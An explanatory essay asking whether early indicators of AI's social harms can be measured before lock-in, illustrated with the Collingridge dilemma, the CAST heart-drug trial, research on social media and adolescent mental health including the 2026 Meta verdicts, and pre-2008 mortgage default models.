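# Can early signs of AI's harm to society be measured before the harm becomes hard to reverse?

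## What makes an indicator early and a harm hard to reverse

A leading indicator is a quantity that changes before a harm appears and helps to predict it. A lagging indicator records harm already done, such as deaths, foreclosures or jobs lost. Safety engineers, ecologists and doctors have long used both. Researchers now want leading indicators for artificial intelligence (AI), which has spread through workplaces, schools and homes faster than they have been able to study its effects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the harms as diffuse and their effects on work, education and politics as hard to forecast.

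Suppose that warehouse staff keep reporting spills on the floor. The number of workers who broke a wrist last year is a lagging indicator. The number of days managers take to respond to a report is a leading indicator. If it rises from two to nine, nobody may have fallen yet, but somebody probably will, and there is still time to clean the floor. *Leading Indicators*, guidance from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, uses response times as an example. It recommends keeping the lagging figures too, to check whether the preventive work had any effect.

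Many leading indicators are proxies, quantities that people measure in place of the harm itself because they can be observed sooner. How early a proxy must be observed depends on when lock-in occurs, the point after which undoing a harm, or the practice that causes it, is impossible or far harder than preventing it.

### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells the book's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could still have altered its design and use without much trouble,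 but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today anyone can measure the damage, but changing the car means changing many other things that have grown up around it.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. He advised people to stop trying to predict and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply and does little damage. Croy objects that keeping decisions easy to correct costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring it either. He also thinks that Collingridge exaggerates our ignorance, and that with most technologies we are somewhere between knowing nothing and knowing too late. The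 makers of an electric car in 1990, for example, could forecast its consequences far better than the carmakers of 1908 could forecast theirs.

Leading indicators belong in that middle ground. Croy's objection applies to them too, since they help little against a harm that nobody has thought to look for. But when people have a rough idea of what might go wrong, indicators can shorten the time before they notice it.

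The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their social effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may choose ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed in the meantime. This is Collingridge's dilemma applied to AI, with a different emphasis. Collingridge thought the problem with waiting was that technologies become entrenched. The report puts more weight on speed, because the best AI systems improve from month to month while a major law takes years to draft, negotiate and carry out. It also warns that an ineffective early rule can itself become entrenched and hard to reverse.

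How fast AI reaches people is disputed. An essay on anticipatory ethics from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the gap between discovery and mass use is narrower for AI than for most earlier technologies, because firms can deliver a new model to billions of people through a software update. The essay acknowledges that this is contentious, since research often takes a long time to become a working product. At either speed, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) supports focusing preventive effort on applications whose effects have not yet appeared but which are close enough to release for people to influence them.

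### Four routes to lock-in

Permanent injury to a person is the plainest example of a harm that is hard to reverse. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) ranks eleven kinds of harm from most to least irreversible. It puts environmental damage first, physical or medical harm third, and financial and occupational harm last, on the ground that restitution, insurance, welfare or a new job can repair most of it. These ranks are judgements about typical cases, and financial harm might be much harder to reverse for a household that waits ten years for restitution. Physical injuries happen to one person at a time, so a warning that comes too late for the first people hurt can still protect others.

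Users and institutions can also come to depend on a technology. A school district that has rebuilt its records, contracts and routines around one supplier's software can leave only at great expense. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a mathematical model of how organisations buy AI, predicts that deeper integration and fewer credible alternatives lead to less monitoring and less effort to reduce harm. It also predicts that paperwork stays at the level purchasing rules require, so compliance looks steady while outcomes get worse. These results are theoretical, but if they are right, dependence makes leaving more expensive and also weakens the measurements that would have given a reason to leave.

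Going back may also require people who remember how to do the work the old way. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes how individually sensible choices could use up that knowledge. It adapts an equation from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who studied how a technology can win because many people already use it. The benefit to one person of handing work to AI is

U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n

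where n is the number of people who already do so, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort the work takes, and r is the gain to each user from every further one. The paper assumes that P falls as n rises, because errors spread unnoticed and people lose the ability to catch them. Yet U keeps rising as long as r is larger than the drop in P that each new user causes, divided by C. Everyone can then have a good reason to go on delegating while the results deteriorate, and by the end few people may be left who could judge the results at all.

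The last way a harm can become hard to reverse is political or commercial entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, describes how groups that benefit from a technology's continued use form around it and obstruct later control. Experts can be among them. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, gives the example of Kehoe, who in the 1930s was the foremost expert on lead in the environment. Officials came to base their limit for safe exposure on his research. Because that limit was wrong, people could take accurate readings for years and still be falsely reassured.

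### Lead time and response time

Lead time is the time between the first readable signal and lock-in. Response time is the time people need to confirm the signal, decide what to do and carry out the remedy. An indicator is useful for preventing lock-in only if

lead time > response time.

The clock stops at lock-in, which may come well before most people can see the harm.

Suppose a housing-benefit office starts using software to decide claims (all numbers here are invented). The office keeps its old procedure, and the clerks who know it, for 36 months and then closes it down, which is the lock-in. In month 10, appeal tribunals begin to overturn more of the office's decisions, but the statistics come out with a delay and first show the rise in month 12. The lead time is therefore 36 − 12 = 24 months. The office needs 6 months to rule out a chance fluctuation, 8 months to decide, and 12 months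 to hand the claims back to clerks. Its response time is 26 months, so it would finish two months after the lock-in.

Publishing the tribunal figures at once would add two months of lead time, making it only equal to the response time. Agreeing beforehand on the rate of overturned decisions that would send claims back to the clerks might cut the time spent deciding from 8 months to 3, and the total response time to 21 months. Keeping the clerks on for another year would extend the lead time to 36 months. Neither of these last two changes requires better measurement. The office could also act in time by skipping the 6 months of checking, but this would cause more false alarms.

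Ecologists face the same condition with regime shifts, large changes in an ecosystem such as the loss of a fish stock. Before some of these shifts, measurements start to fluctuate more widely, or each one becomes more like the one before it. In *Turning back from the brink*, Biggs, Carpenter and Brock examined whether such signs leave enough time to act. They found that large increases in the indicators come only once the shift has begun, often too late for managers to stop it. They recommend working out critical levels of an indicator, which could give earlier warning than waiting to detect a change in it, and creating policy processes that let society respond faster.

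According to *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, warning signs fail to appear if something pushes the ecosystem rapidly into a degraded state, if a shock is too large, or if the observations are too imprecise. Ecosystems are a weak guide to societies, but a technology that spreads by software update looks more like the rapid case than a gradual one.

Open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, are an extreme example because their developers cannot recall them after release. Harms that depend on the model being in circulation are partly locked in on the day of release, so any warning early enough to prevent this has to come from tests beforehand. Bengio and colleagues report that such tests do not reliably predict how a model behaves in the real world.

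### Five tests

The same five questions apply to an indicator for social media, mortgage lending, industrial robots or AI.

1. Did the quantity move before the harm did?
2. Could somebody read it at the time? Plenty of data series look like warnings to a person who already knows what happened next. The figures had to exist then, and somebody free to act on them had to have access.
3. Is there a causal link between the quantity and the harm, or did the two merely rise together?
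4. How long was the lead time?
5. How often does the signal mislead, either by rising when no harm follows or by staying flat when harm does?

Relying on raw counts is a common mistake with the last of these. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the example of chatbots and self-harm. The estimated number of incidents rose between two periods, but chatbot use rose considerably faster, so the harm per use fell. Anyone looking only at the count would have concluded that the chatbots were becoming more dangerous. The count therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of exposure, meaning how much people come into contact with the technology. The count still matters, because more people were harmed in the second period even though the average conversation was safer.

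A low count can mislead too. Some harms are so private or diffuse that nobody reports them, and for those the framework recommends population surveys and data from the companies. Other harms have not had time to appear, a gap in the data that statisticians call censoring.

### Why correlation is not enough

In heart medicine, one indicator looked good on every count except causation. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, and those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. Suppressing them seemed likely to save lives, so the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested the drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

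Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a registry entry, describes the trial's design. Enrolment began at 27 clinical centres in June 1987. Doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to find those whose extra heartbeats the drugs suppressed, and only those patients entered the main trial. The trial then randomly assigned them to one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or a placebo. It was double-blind, so neither the patients nor their doctors knew who received which. This was a very favourable test of the proxy, because every patient in the trial had already shown the desired response.

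In April 1989 the trial's organisers stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide because too many of them were dying. According to the final count in Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) died over an average of 10 months, against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). Disturbances of heart rhythm, which the drugs were prescribed to prevent, killed 43 people in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The investigators could not explain the mechanism behind the extra deaths.

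Without the placebo group, the harm would have been easy to miss. A doctor watching only the treated patients would have seen their extra heartbeats disappear, and might not have found 63 deaths among 755 heart attack survivors unusual.

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989), published in the same month that the CAST organisers stopped the two drugs, set a strict criterion for relying on a proxy in such a comparison. The treatment may affect the true outcome only in ways that the proxy captures, so once a doctor knows the full history of the proxy in a patient, learning which treatment the patient received must add nothing to the doctor's knowledge of the risk of that outcome. The proxy must also carry some information about the outcome.

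For CAST, this would require that two patients with the same record of extra beats, one on flecainide and one on placebo, have the same risk of death. If that had been true, and if extra beats were dangerous, patients on the drugs would have died at a lower rate than patients on placebo. They died at more than twice the rate, so the drugs must have been killing people in a way that did not show up in the count of extra beats.

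Whether a proxy meets the criterion depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice notes that blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when researchers compare two blood-pressure drugs, but is unlikely to do so when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about using proxies at all. In an earlier study of heart disease, the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, the treated group did better than the control group on blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not follow. Statisticians have since developed looser standards, which examine how closely a treatment's effect on the proxy matches its effect on the true outcome. Those standards still need data on the true outcome, which nobody has yet for a new technology.

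A measure can therefore predict harm well and still be a bad target. Extra heartbeats did identify patients at higher risk, but doctors made the mistake of treating the beats as if they were the risk itself. Similarly, the number of complaints about an app may track the harm closely for years, until the company moves the complaint form to a page that few users find. Complaints then fall while the harm stays the same, so the past correlation no longer shows how much harm there is.

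## Social media and the mental health of young people

Depression and anxiety among adolescents rose in many Western countries during the 2010s, as smartphones and social media became a normal part of growing up. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, cite PISA, an international survey of school pupils. Between 2015 and 2018, the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data, and rose significantly only in South Korea. Researchers still disagree about how much of this decline social media caused. Some of the best evidence comes from much earlier, when Facebook was a website for college students.

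### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook launched at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when it opened to the general public. Students could usually join only once it had reached their own college. A staggered rollout like this lets researchers compare people who have a technology with people who don't have it yet.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used Facebook's rollout to colleges to estimate how the site affected students. The paper matched the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges to 17 waves of a national survey of student health, which included questions about depression and anxiety.

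The study used a method called difference-in-differences to deal with two problems. Facebook went first to selective colleges, whose students may already have been different, so comparing colleges with and without it could be misleading. Comparing each college before and after Facebook arrived could also be misleading, because students everywhere may have been getting unhappier.

In an invented example, 20 per cent of students at one college report severe distress in spring 2004, and 24 per cent do a year later, after Facebook has arrived. At a second college, which does not have Facebook yet, the share rises from 16 to 18 per cent over the same year. The increase is 4 points at the first college and 2 at the second, so the estimated effect of Facebook is 4 − 2 = 2 percentage points. By spring 2006 the second college has Facebook too, so it can no longer serve as a comparison.

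With hundreds of colleges and many survey waves, the same idea becomes an equation:

Y = c + w + β·F + e

Y is a student's score on an index of poor mental health. F is 1 if Facebook has reached the student's college and 0 if it has not, and β is the estimated effect of Facebook on the score. The constant c accounts for lasting differences between colleges, and the constant w, one for each survey wave, accounts for changes that affected students everywhere. e covers everything else.

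Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook's arrival at a college worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a unit based on how much people normally differ on a measure.) Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The economists interpreted their evidence on the causes as suggesting that Facebook led students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

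The estimate depends on the assumption that, without Facebook, mental health at the early and late colleges would have changed at the same pace. Nobody can observe that directly, but the economists checked whether mental health in the two groups was already changing at different rates before Facebook came, and found no sign of it. Something else that reached the same colleges in the same order, at the same time, could still distort the result, but it is hard to think of a good candidate.

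A bolder claim in the paper is that Facebook could account for about 24 per cent of the later rise in severe depression among college students. The reasoning is a simple division:

share explained = (effect on the rate of severe depression × share of students newly exposed) / later rise in the rate.

If Facebook's arrival added 1.2 percentage points to the rate of severe depression, every student became exposed, and the rate later rose by 5 points, Facebook would account for 1.2/5, or 24 per cent, of the rise (the point figures are again invented). This assumes that the effect stayed the same size for well over a decade, that it applied to nearly all students, and that surveys years apart measured severe depression the same way. If the effect had halved as students got used to the site, the share would be 12 per cent.

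The first of these assumptions is the weakest. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* that Facebook had no news feed during the college rollout, so its effects two decades later could be quite different. They could be larger, since Haidt and Rausch put the average American teenager's time on social media at nearly five hours a day, and students in 2004 could not use Facebook while walking around campus. The 0.085 is a good estimate for those colleges in those years, but the 24 per cent is better read as a rough guess.

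Students filled in the surveys during the rollout, but the analysis appeared in 2022. A researcher with the survey answers and the rollout dates could have made a first estimate before Instagram existed. The survey's owners would have had to release data by college, and a researcher would have had to think of checking whether a website that most people regarded as harmless affected mental health. An effect this small might also have been hard to tell from chance with fewer waves of data.

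### What Meta measured

Meta, then called Facebook, could ask its users directly. In 2018 its researchers surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users about problematic use. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (Cheng, Burke and Davis, 2019) gave 3.1 per cent as an upper estimate of the share of users with problematic use, counting those who reported both a serious effect on their sleep, work or relationships and trouble controlling their use.

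Lawyers for school districts suing Meta later alleged that the company had left out a further 55 per cent of respondents, who had milder problems. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported another internal estimate, that about one in eight users used Facebook compulsively in a way that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. These figures range from 3 to 58 per cent mainly because the thresholds differ. For an early warning, which threshold is chosen matters less than using the same one every year, so that a rise is visible.

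In 2019 Instagram began an experiment called Project Daisy, which hid the number of "likes" on posts from some users in the hope that they would compare themselves with others less. It made hiding likes optional in 2021. According to the documents that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained, hiding likes did not change overall measures of well-being. The states that sued Meta in 2023 alleged that it did reduce negative social comparison. Both could be true, because social comparison is a proxy, and improving a proxy may do little for the outcome people care about, as with the extra heartbeats in the heart trial.

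Meta's Project Mercury, which press accounts date to either 2019 or 2020, tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to a brief by the school districts' lawyers that became public in November 2025, those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, and Meta ended the project without publishing the result. Meta replied that the method was flawed and that the test had shown only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

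That worry is reasonable, because people know whether they have left Facebook, whereas neither patients nor doctors in the heart trial knew who was taking the real drug. But the worry is a reason to run a better test, and Meta took part in one with Allcott and colleagues in autumn 2020.

Haidt and Rausch cite another internal survey, of teenage Instagram users in six countries, in which one in three girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse and 22 per cent said it made them better. Meta answered in 2021 that it had put the question only to girls who had said they had such issues. It added that for each of the study's other 11 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. In a separate internal survey of 50,590 users in ten countries, 37 per cent of teenage girls often or always saw posts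 that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26 per cent of users overall.

The largest was the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey, led in 2021 by Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at the company. It asked 237,923 Instagram users what had happened to them in the past week. According to Haidt and Rausch, 13 per cent of those aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances, 13 per cent had seen violent, bloody or disturbing images, and 28 per cent had witnessed bullying.

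Meta was publishing a far more reassuring figure at the time. For the third quarter of 2021 it reported that bullying and harassment made up between 5 and 6 of every 10,000 views of content on Instagram. The two figures are compatible. If a teenager sees n posts in a week, and each independently has a chance p of being bullying, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each post has a 0.05 per cent chance of showing bullying, a teenager who looks at 660 posts in a week, or fewer than a hundred a day, has a 28 per cent chance of seeing some. The definitions also differ, since Meta counted content that broke its rules, while teenagers in the survey could report anything they thought was bullying. The survey is more useful to a parent who wants to know what a week on Instagram is like.

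The BEEF survey also included a holdout group of users from whom the company withheld product changes so that it could measure the effects of those changes. For example, if Instagram introduced a warning that appears before a user posts an insulting comment, and bullying reports fell more among users with the warning than in the holdout group, the warning probably helped. A similar fall in both groups might be due to something else, such as the summer holidays. The comparison can also show that a much-advertised safety feature does nothing. It cannot measure the effect of Instagram as a whole, because the holdout group still uses Instagram. It will also understate the effect of a change that indirectly protects the holdout group, as the warning would if it led other users to post fewer insulting comments.

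Outsiders know about most of this research because employees leaked it or lawyers obtained it. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and communications, which the company had to hand over in discovery. Leakers and lawyers pick out documents that show harm, and a study that found no harm is unlikely to reach a newspaper. Meta had the opposite incentive when it decided what to publish. The documents are therefore strong evidence of what Meta's staff had measured by a given date, but much weaker evidence of how harmful the products were on balance.

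### How large is the effect?

Allcott and colleagues ran the largest experiments so far on leaving social media, as part of a study of the 2020 US election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks.

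Paying both groups to leave addressed the kind of objection that Meta raised to Project Mercury. Both groups knew they were in a study about deactivating an account, so they differed only in how long they stayed away and how much they earned. Meta helped run the experiments, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

At the end of the experiment, participants rated how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. On an index of the three answers, people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the control group. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041. The Facebook result is unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain, because the researchers examined 61 outcomes and some would look significant by chance. After they corrected for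 this, the Instagram result no longer met the standard they had set in advance.

By comparison, the average psychological intervention improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, and a different index of young people's emotional state worsened by 0.37 between 2008 and 2022. Dividing 0.041 by 0.37 would not show how much of that decline Instagram explains, because the participants were adults and the experiment tested five extra weeks away at a tense political moment. People also moved most of the time they saved on Facebook, and all of the time they saved on Instagram, to other apps on their phones, so the experiment mostly compared Instagram with other apps, such as TikTok and games.

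Haidt and Rausch think the harm to adolescents is much greater than such numbers suggest. They argue separately that social media is not reasonably safe for adolescents now, and that its spread in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness that followed. They acknowledge that the second claim is harder to establish, because surveys and experiments done today cannot settle on their own what happened more than a decade ago.

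Haidt and Rausch base part of their case on harms that can be identified without an index of well-being, such as sexual extortion and cyberbullying. They say no researcher disputes that these happen to millions of adolescents a year. They also rely on what young people report. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, 25 per cent of American teenage girls said social media harmed their mental health and 50 per cent said it hurt their sleep. Teenagers also reported benefits, with 74 per cent saying it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. Haidt and Rausch reply that many teenagers would report benefits from alcohol as well.

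They openly call their essay the case for the prosecution, and they ask readers to apply the civil standard of proof, whether social media is more likely than not to be unsafe, instead of demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt. If they are wrong, they argue, the main consequence is that children wait until 16 for an account, whereas wrongly declaring the platforms safe would leave millions with worse mental health. This argument has merit, but it assumes that a false alarm would do little harm. The harm might be large for a lonely 14-year-old whose only friends are online.

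Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) disagree with them about both the size of the effect and its cause. Przybylski's earlier work with Amy Orben, *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), is one of the main sources of scepticism. Using surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, they found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Even that correlation may not be causal, since unhappy teenagers may use their phones more. But their measure included activities such as television and games, which could hide a stronger link with social media.

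Another reason to be careful with correlations is that they may overstate or understate the harm. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the effects of one person leaving social media can show what happens when everybody joins. A girl who gives up Instagram for six weeks still has friends who use it to arrange their evenings, so she may escape some of the harm but also miss those evenings. Haidt and Rausch cite research led by Leonardo Bursztyn in which American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. If most others on campus gave up the apps too, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would on average have paid for this to happen. Braghieri and colleagues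 measure the effect on a whole campus, which may be one reason their estimate is larger, but the product they studied no longer exists in that form.

### Small averages and serious harm

An effect of 0.060 or 0.085 standard deviations is probably negligible for a typical user, but it can still add many people to the group with severe problems. If distress scores follow a bell curve and the worst 5 per cent of students need treatment, worsening everybody's score by 0.085 standard deviations raises the share who need treatment to about 5.9 per cent. Among a million students, that is roughly 9,400 more who need treatment, although hardly anyone would notice the change in themselves.

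The harm may also be very unevenly spread. An average worsening of 0.06 could mean that everyone is slightly worse off, or that nine people in ten are unaffected and the tenth worsens by 0.6. It could also mean that half the users improve by 0.1 while a tenth worsen by 1.1, since (0.5 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 1.1) = −0.06. It would be reasonable to tell parents that the effect is small only in the first case.

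Researchers can't tell from the average alone which of these is happening, so they have to look for a hidden group of victims rather than infer one. Allcott and colleagues, whose participants included no children, found that women aged 18 to 24 seemed to account for the Instagram effect and people over 35 for the Facebook effect. They had not planned these comparisons, so the pattern could be a coincidence and needs to be tested in a new experiment.

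### The 2026 verdicts

Two American juries decided cases about these harms in March 2026. MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that the jury in New Mexico decided Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were and had put young users at risk of sexual exploitation and damage to their mental health. The jury set the penalty at $375 million. In August the judge added $567 million and ordered changes to the platforms, including a limit on how many hours people under 17 can spend on them. Meta said it would appeal, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

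The other case, in Los Angeles, concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, who said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm, and awarded $3 million in damages plus another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial in early June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

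The Los Angeles verdict shows only that the jurors, after hearing five weeks of evidence, thought the companies' negligence had contributed substantially to the problems of one woman, Kaley. Civil juries need only find this more likely than not. The jurors did not estimate how many other users the platforms had harmed, and their verdict is consistent with an average effect of zero across all users. A verdict for the companies would not have shown that the products were safe for everybody else, either. New Mexico's case was broader, but it was largely about what Meta had told the public about risks it knew of. An appeal court could overturn either judgment for legal reasons unrelated to the science, such as the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

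Settlements provide even less evidence of causation, and most of the later cases have ended in one. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) notes that the settlement needed a court's approval. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that two teenagers settled with Meta, TikTok and YouTube in a second Los Angeles trial. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, then settled with the teenagers during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Thousands of other lawsuits were pending.

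Under its agreement with the states, Meta is to impose a hard cap on teenagers' daily use, stop push notifications during school hours and limit "like" counts. Project Daisy, a similar measure, gives little reason to expect much from limiting "like" counts alone. An independent auditor will check the protections, but Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* explains that most of the auditor's recommendations are non-binding. Meta (2026) argued that the measures would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. Meta has an obvious interest in binding its rivals, but the deactivation experiment gives its argument some support, since people who left Instagram spent the time on other apps.

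### Applying the five tests

The college surveys recorded harm that had already reached the first students to get Facebook. They were a lagging indicator for those students, but could have been a leading indicator for the hundreds of millions of people who joined later. Most of Meta's known surveys came much later, when adolescents' well-being had been falling for several years, so they could be a leading indicator only for younger children who had yet to open an account.

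Few people could read any of these quantities at the time.

| Data from | Quantity | Who held the data | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2008 | Students' mental health before and after Facebook reached their college | The survey's owners | 2022, as an effect of Facebook |
| 2018 | Problematic use of Facebook | Meta | 2019 in part, 2025 in more detail |
| From 2019 | Effects of hiding "likes" (Project Daisy) | Meta | 2021 |
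| 2019 or 2020 | Effects of a week off Facebook (Project Mercury) | Meta | 2025 |
| 2020 | Effects of six weeks off Facebook or Instagram | Meta and independent academics | 2025 |
| 2021 | Bad experiences on Instagram in the past week (BEEF) | Meta | 2023 |

The most convincing evidence on causation comes from the staggered rollout and the 2020 experiments. Both point to a small average harm, but neither included adolescents. The internal surveys did, but teenagers may be mistaken when they blame Instagram for their anxiety or credit it with helping.

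The lead time depends on when one dates the lock-in. Haidt and Rausch date constant access to social media on smartphones from around 2012, after which a teenager could hardly leave without losing touch with friends. If researchers had analysed the college surveys in 2008, they would have had about four years of lead time, but the analysis came ten years too late. The lock-in is not complete, since courts and regulators can still change how the apps work, but such changes often come too late for individuals. For example, a girl who was 13 when she answered the BEEF survey in 2021 turned 18 in the year that Meta agreed to cap teenagers' hours.

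Meta's published rate of bullying was misleading because it stayed low while more than a quarter of its youngest users saw bullying every week. Self-reports can instead overstate harm. Since 2021 newspapers have told teenagers that Instagram is bad for them, and some may now blame it for unhappiness they would have felt anyway. Repeating a survey with the same questions, alongside a holdout group, would help to separate a change in the product from a change in its reputation, because both groups read the same newspapers.

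## Automated lending before and after the 2008 mortgage crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and investors could buy monthly records of how millions of Americans were repaying their mortgages, whereas few people outside Meta could see its surveys. The statistical models they built on such records badly underestimated how many borrowers would default. Mortgages are therefore a good test of whether plentiful data lead to a warning when many skilled people have money at stake.

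Automated lending can also harm individual borrowers by refusing them, overcharging them or giving them loans they cannot repay. These harms happen outside financial crises too, and a bank can cause them while making a profit.

### How models came to decide loans

*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) describes how a typical scoring model works. A lender uses the records of past borrowers to estimate how strongly each characteristic, such as a missed payment, is associated with default. When somebody applies for a loan, software uses these estimates to calculate a score from that person's credit file. The lender uses the score to help decide whether to approve the loan and at what price. This can take seconds for a credit card, but for a mortgage somebody usually has to value the house as well.

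The best-known American credit score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850 and mainly summarises a person's history of missed payments. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, introduced software that used credit scores to assess applications. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) describes the "rate sheets" that lenders published every day during the boom. A simple rate sheet was a grid with credit scores along one side, loan-to-value ratios (the loan divided by the value of the house) along the other, and an interest rate in each cell. Applicants who scored below 620 rarely qualified for an ordinary mortgage, and many took a more expensive "subprime" loan instead.

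Investors also relied on models to value those loans. Lenders sold most subprime mortgages to firms that pooled them and sold investors a claim on the payments, a practice called securitization. The investors never met the borrowers, so they depended on rating agencies, which used models of borrower default to estimate the expected losses on each pool.

### Following each vintage

Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2008), in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, studied records of about half of the subprime mortgages that American lenders made between 2001 and 2007. They grouped the loans by vintage, the year in which they were made, and compared the vintages at the same age.

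The more obvious measure, the share of all current loans that are in trouble, can mislead. In August 2007 Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, said that serious delinquencies on fixed-rate subprime mortgages had been "fairly stable". That was true of these mortgages as a whole, but fixed-rate loans had become less popular, so older loans made up more and more of the pool and obscured the poor record of the 2006 loans.

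Demyanyk and Van Hemert counted a borrower as delinquent once a payment was at least 60 days late. If p₁ is the share of a vintage that falls behind for the first time in month 1, p₂ the share of the remaining borrowers who do so in month 2, and so on, the share that has fallen behind by month t is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₜ).

If 1 per cent of the remaining borrowers fall behind each month, for example, 11.4 per cent have done so after a year.

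These raw rates still mix up bad loans with bad luck, since a careful lender's borrowers may also fall behind when unemployment rises. The economists therefore estimated the monthly chance p for each loan with the equation

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·x + v.

The number a depends on the age of the loan. The list x contains the data on the borrower, the loan and the economy, including the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the change in local house prices since the borrower took out the loan and the change in unemployment. The weights b measure how much each of these matters. The last term, v, has one value for each vintage and measures how much more likely a borrower from that year was to fall behind than the other terms predict. Demyanyk and Van Hemert interpret it as the quality of the loans.

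The table converts their estimates into multipliers on the odds of falling behind, p/(1 − p). A higher number means more risk.

| Vintage | Unexplained risk, v (2001 = 1) | House prices alone (average = 1) | All recorded factors (average = 1) | Unexplained × recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 2002 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 2003 | 1.27 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
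| 2004 | 1.64 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| 2005 | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.63 |
| 2006 | 1.91 | 1.24 | 1.57 | 3.00 |
| 2007 | 1.95 | 1.39 | 1.75 | 3.41 |

Unexplained risk rose six years in a row, although the last increase is small and could be due to chance. The raw outcome alone, in the last column, made lending look safer between 2001 and 2003. The 2001 loans did badly because interest rates were high, credit scores were low and house prices rose slowly. The 2003 and 2004 loans did well largely because house prices rose fast and interest rates were low.

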